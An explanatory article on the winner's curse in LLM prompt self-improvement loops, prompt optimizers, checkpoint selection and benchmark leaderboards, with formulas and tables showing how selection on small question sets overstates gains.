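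*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the winner's curse in loops where a model rewrites its own instruction, the text that precedes every question it answers. In each of 20 rounds, the model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A program scores each new version on a small *selection set* of questions. Under *greedy* acceptance, the best new version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. Every round uses the same selection set.

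These loops change only the model's instruction, not its parameters. But the same arithmetic applies when developers train a model and keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

Much of the luck here comes from which questions are chosen. An instruction that happens to suit the 16 questions in a selection set will suit them every time, so this error can be detected only by testing on new questions. An untrained control would not detect it, because the control answers the same questions again.

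### The best of four candidates

Suppose the true scores of *K* candidates vary with a standard deviation *s*, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation *e*. If both are normally distributed, the spread of the measured scores and the reliability of the differences between candidates are

σ = √(s² + e²)

h² = s²/σ²

Let κ be the average of the highest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner's measured score is then σκ above the average candidate's, but only a share h² of that lead is real, because of regression to the mean. The rest is the winner's curse:

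overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

If the true spread is 2 points and the error is 6, σ is 6.3 and h² is 0.1. The best of four candidates seems to lead the average by 6.5 points but really leads by about 0.65, so its score is about 5.9 points too high. Trying sixteen candidates raises the real lead to only 1.1 points and the overstatement to 10. With four candidates and sixteen times as many questions, the error falls to 1.5 points, the best candidate's real lead rises to 1.6, and the overstatement falls to 0.9.

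The formula describes the best candidate whether or not the loop accepts it. Accepting only candidates that appear to improve accuracy adds another selection effect, which matters most when the proposals are bad. Suppose a single rewrite lowers accuracy by 6 points and its measured gain has a standard error of 6 points. The rewrite has a 16% chance of appearing to improve accuracy. When it does, its measured gain averages +3.2 points, which is 9.2 points too high.

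### What the loops gained

Hu and Tang fixed their main study's design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. They used two Qwen2.5 models and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." They ran the loop eight times for each size of selection set and scored the final instruction on 600 *held-out* questions, which the loop never used. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, in points. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

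| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Gap, 16 questions | Gap, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 questions in the selection set, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high. On Banking77, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly. Easy selection sets can't explain this, because the starting instruction scored as well on them as on the held-out questions, on average. That comparison comes from loops that used the same eight selection sets with a much stricter acceptance rule and never changed their instruction.

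A larger selection set brought bigger real gains on TREC, but no significant increase on GSM8K.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites raised accuracy, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered it by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Larger and newer models did little better in these later rounds.

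The theory predicted the average overstatement well for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, it used a spread of true effects from earlier runs to predict 9.0 points, and the loops overstated these gains by 9.1. But the prediction was 4 points too high for the smaller model on TREC and 6 points too low on Banking77, with only four to six accepted changes each.

For changes accepted later, against an instruction that had already won a round, the measured gains were too high by only 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in theory. Hu and Tang suggest that luck had already inflated the earlier winner's score on the reused questions, so a challenger had to be better or even luckier to beat it. They call this possible effect *lock-in*, and it could block real improvements as well as harmful changes.

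Drawing new questions every round removes the hurdle, but it didn't help in the one setting tested. Over three runs, the loops accepted 33 changes instead of 16, and the average held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are weak evidence, but the result is plausible when most proposals are harmful, because each new set of questions gives a bad rewrite another chance to score well by luck.

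### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each change. *PACE* (2026) describes greedy acceptance as repeated testing against the same noise, and replaces it with a test that stays valid however many times the data are checked. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a paired test that accepts an edit only if the edit reliably fixes more questions than it breaks.

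Such tests can reject real improvements when the selection set is small. With 16 questions, the smallest gain that passes McNemar's test, a standard test for flips, is five questions going from wrong to right and none going the other way, or 31 points. The rule in *PACE* requires at least eight more gains than losses, or 50 points. The average first rewrite on TREC improved the Qwen2.5 models by only about 5 to 7 points, so both tests would usually reject it. In whole runs on TREC, loops that used McNemar's test gained 7.4 and 12.3 points less than greedy loops.

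Two milder rules didn't beat greedy acceptance either. One chose the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, it ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a standard error of 1.2. The other used earlier runs to estimate how often rewrites help and by how much, then accepted a change only if its expected true gain was positive. It ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1, so a substantial benefit over greedy acceptance is unlikely.

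The second rule had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, drawing new questions for each. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the second rule did 0.77 points better than greedy. That advantage may disappear in whole runs because reusing questions already makes greedy acceptance more cautious. They tested the *PACE* rule itself only on single decisions.

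### A better starting point and two prompt optimizers

One-sentence instructions leave a lot of room for real improvement, so Hu and Tang also started loops from a competent instruction, using the newer model Qwen3.5-4B. They also ran two published prompt optimizers on the same model. GEPA rewrites an instruction based on its failures and returns the version with the highest score on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions, then searches it for the best one. The table compares each method's gain on its own selection questions with its gain on the 600 held-out questions.

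| Method and task | Measured gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Measured gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA from one sentence, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
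| GEPA from strong start, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from strong start, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's measured gain from a strong start was 25 points on both tasks, but its real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The gains in GEPA's own paper come from separate test sets, so these figures are no reason to doubt them.

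GEPA's real gains were no smaller with 16 questions than with 256. Both versions had the same scoring budget, so the 16-question version could try far more instructions. When starting from the one-sentence instruction, it collected 91 candidates, compared with 9 for the 256-question version. The extra search seems to have made up for choosing less accurately among the candidates. But more candidates and more noise both increase the winner's curse, so a small set can work well for searching and still be useless for measuring the result.

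MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions with either set, so a larger set could only improve the choice. On TREC, the larger set doubled the real gain.

The formula is less accurate for GEPA. When GEPA starts from a one-sentence prompt on TREC and uses 16 validation questions, the formula predicts an overstatement of 14.1 points, but the actual overstatement was 26.5. GEPA builds its candidates from earlier winners on the same validation set, so chance has already raised their scores on that set before the final choice.

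### Scoring the start and the end on fresh questions

A simple way to estimate the gain without bias is to score only the first and last instructions on questions that played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang compared this with two estimates that need no new questions: the gain on the selection set, and that gain after shrinking each winner's lead by the loop's own estimate of h². The table gives each estimate's average error and typical (root-mean-square) error, in points, relative to the gain on 300 other held-out questions. Noise in that reference gain adds a little to the typical errors.

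| Estimate of the gain | Average error, loops with 16 questions | Typical error | Average error, loops with 256 questions | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Selection set, shrunk | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 16 fresh questions | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| 64 fresh questions | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

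Using 64 fresh questions takes 128 answers, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 questions needs to score its candidates. The fresh questions remove the bias, but a single estimate is still off by about 6 points. The average true gain in these loops was only 6.2 points, so one estimate can't show whether a particular loop worked. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

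When a loop selects on 256 questions, its score on those questions is biased but typically closer to the true value than an unbiased score from 64 fresh questions. The fresh questions are still better for averaging over many loops, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. If a developer runs ten loops and publishes the one that scores best on the fresh questions, that score is biased too, because the developer used those questions to choose.

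Shrinking nearly removes the average bias without any new questions, but in greedy loops with 16 questions, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task. Shrinking also can't correct luck that all the candidates share.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, get more use out of a limited number of fresh questions. They freeze a shortlist of candidates after the search, then repeatedly split the fresh questions in two. One part determines how much weight each candidate gets, the other scores the candidates, and the final estimate averages over the splits. This keeps selection separate from scoring, but in their main experiments the weights are almost equal. A candidate that scores 70% gets a weight of 0.52, against 0.48 for one that scores 60%. The final estimate is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, which,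 as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, can differ from the score of the version a developer will use.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training does change the parameters, but picking the checkpoint with the highest score still tends to overstate the improvement. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 fine-tuning runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. It was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it but only 0.05 points better on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34), so nearly all of its apparent advantage was luck.

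Choosing on separate validation questions avoids this bias, but it didn't find measurably better models either. In 60 mathematics runs, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat the last checkpoint by 0.01 points on new questions. The interval ran from −0.33 to +0.35, so a small benefit is still possible. Choosing by validation accuracy beat choosing by validation loss (how well the model predicts the reference answers) by 0.71 points, but that was because validation loss picked checkpoints 0.70 points worse than the last one. A paper that compared only these two methods could report a significant improvement even though neither was measurably better than keeping the last checkpoint.

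Developers who subtract an ordinary baseline score from the best checkpoint's score inflate the gain, because they chose only the checkpoint's score for being high. This bias is called the winner's curse. If the 30 checkpoints behind the 1.7-point range that Heineman and colleagues measured were all equally good, picking the highest would add about 0.85 points to the gain. Small tests increase this bias. *What Broke & Why* mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

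### Correcting the top of a leaderboard

Public leaderboards also select the highest score, from models that many different teams have built. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the resulting error from the published results on each task, without any new questions. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 programming tasks in their data, the correction works as follows:

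1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Subtract the new winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on fewer tasks contain more noise.

Some gaps in the published ranking are due to luck, and drawing all 500 tasks each time would treat them as real. Smaller draws add more noise, so nearly tied entries change places more often. In a simulation based on this leaderboard, the smaller draws left a bias of 0.21 points in the winner's score, compared with 0.46 for draws of all 500.

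Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. Third place falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1. After the correction, the leading group contains thirteen entries that the test can't rank.

Xu and colleagues also note that the top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. They advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead is larger than the estimated overstatement. That standard is somewhat too strict, because the previous leader's score was also inflated by the winner's curse, and subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the error.

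They tested the correction by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranking the entries on one half and scoring the winner on the other. The average size of the winner's bias fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias shrank on 12 benchmarks and grew on two, where the leader was well ahead and had won mainly on ability. On one of these two, the pooled LiveBench tasks, the winner's score went from 0.24 points too high to 0.61 too low. On LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after correction. The correction also made some lower-ranked scores less accurate, such as third place on LiveBench's language tasks, which went from 1.6 points too low to 3.0 too low.

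The correction reduces the error in any single score much less than it reduces the average bias. In the simulation, it cut the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55. Even subtracting the exact average bias would leave a typical error of about 1.4, because luck inflates some winning scores more than others and we can't tell from the scores which ones.

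It also covers only luck in the choice of tasks, because it treats each entry's published answers as fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs on this benchmark can differ by several points. If a team ran its system several times and submitted the best result, the score contains a second winner's curse that can't be detected from the leaderboard's data. A larger benchmark would reduce the overstatement that comes from task choice. Xu and colleagues calculate that about 630 tasks would keep the expected overstatement on SWE-bench Verified to one point, and about 2,500 to half a point.
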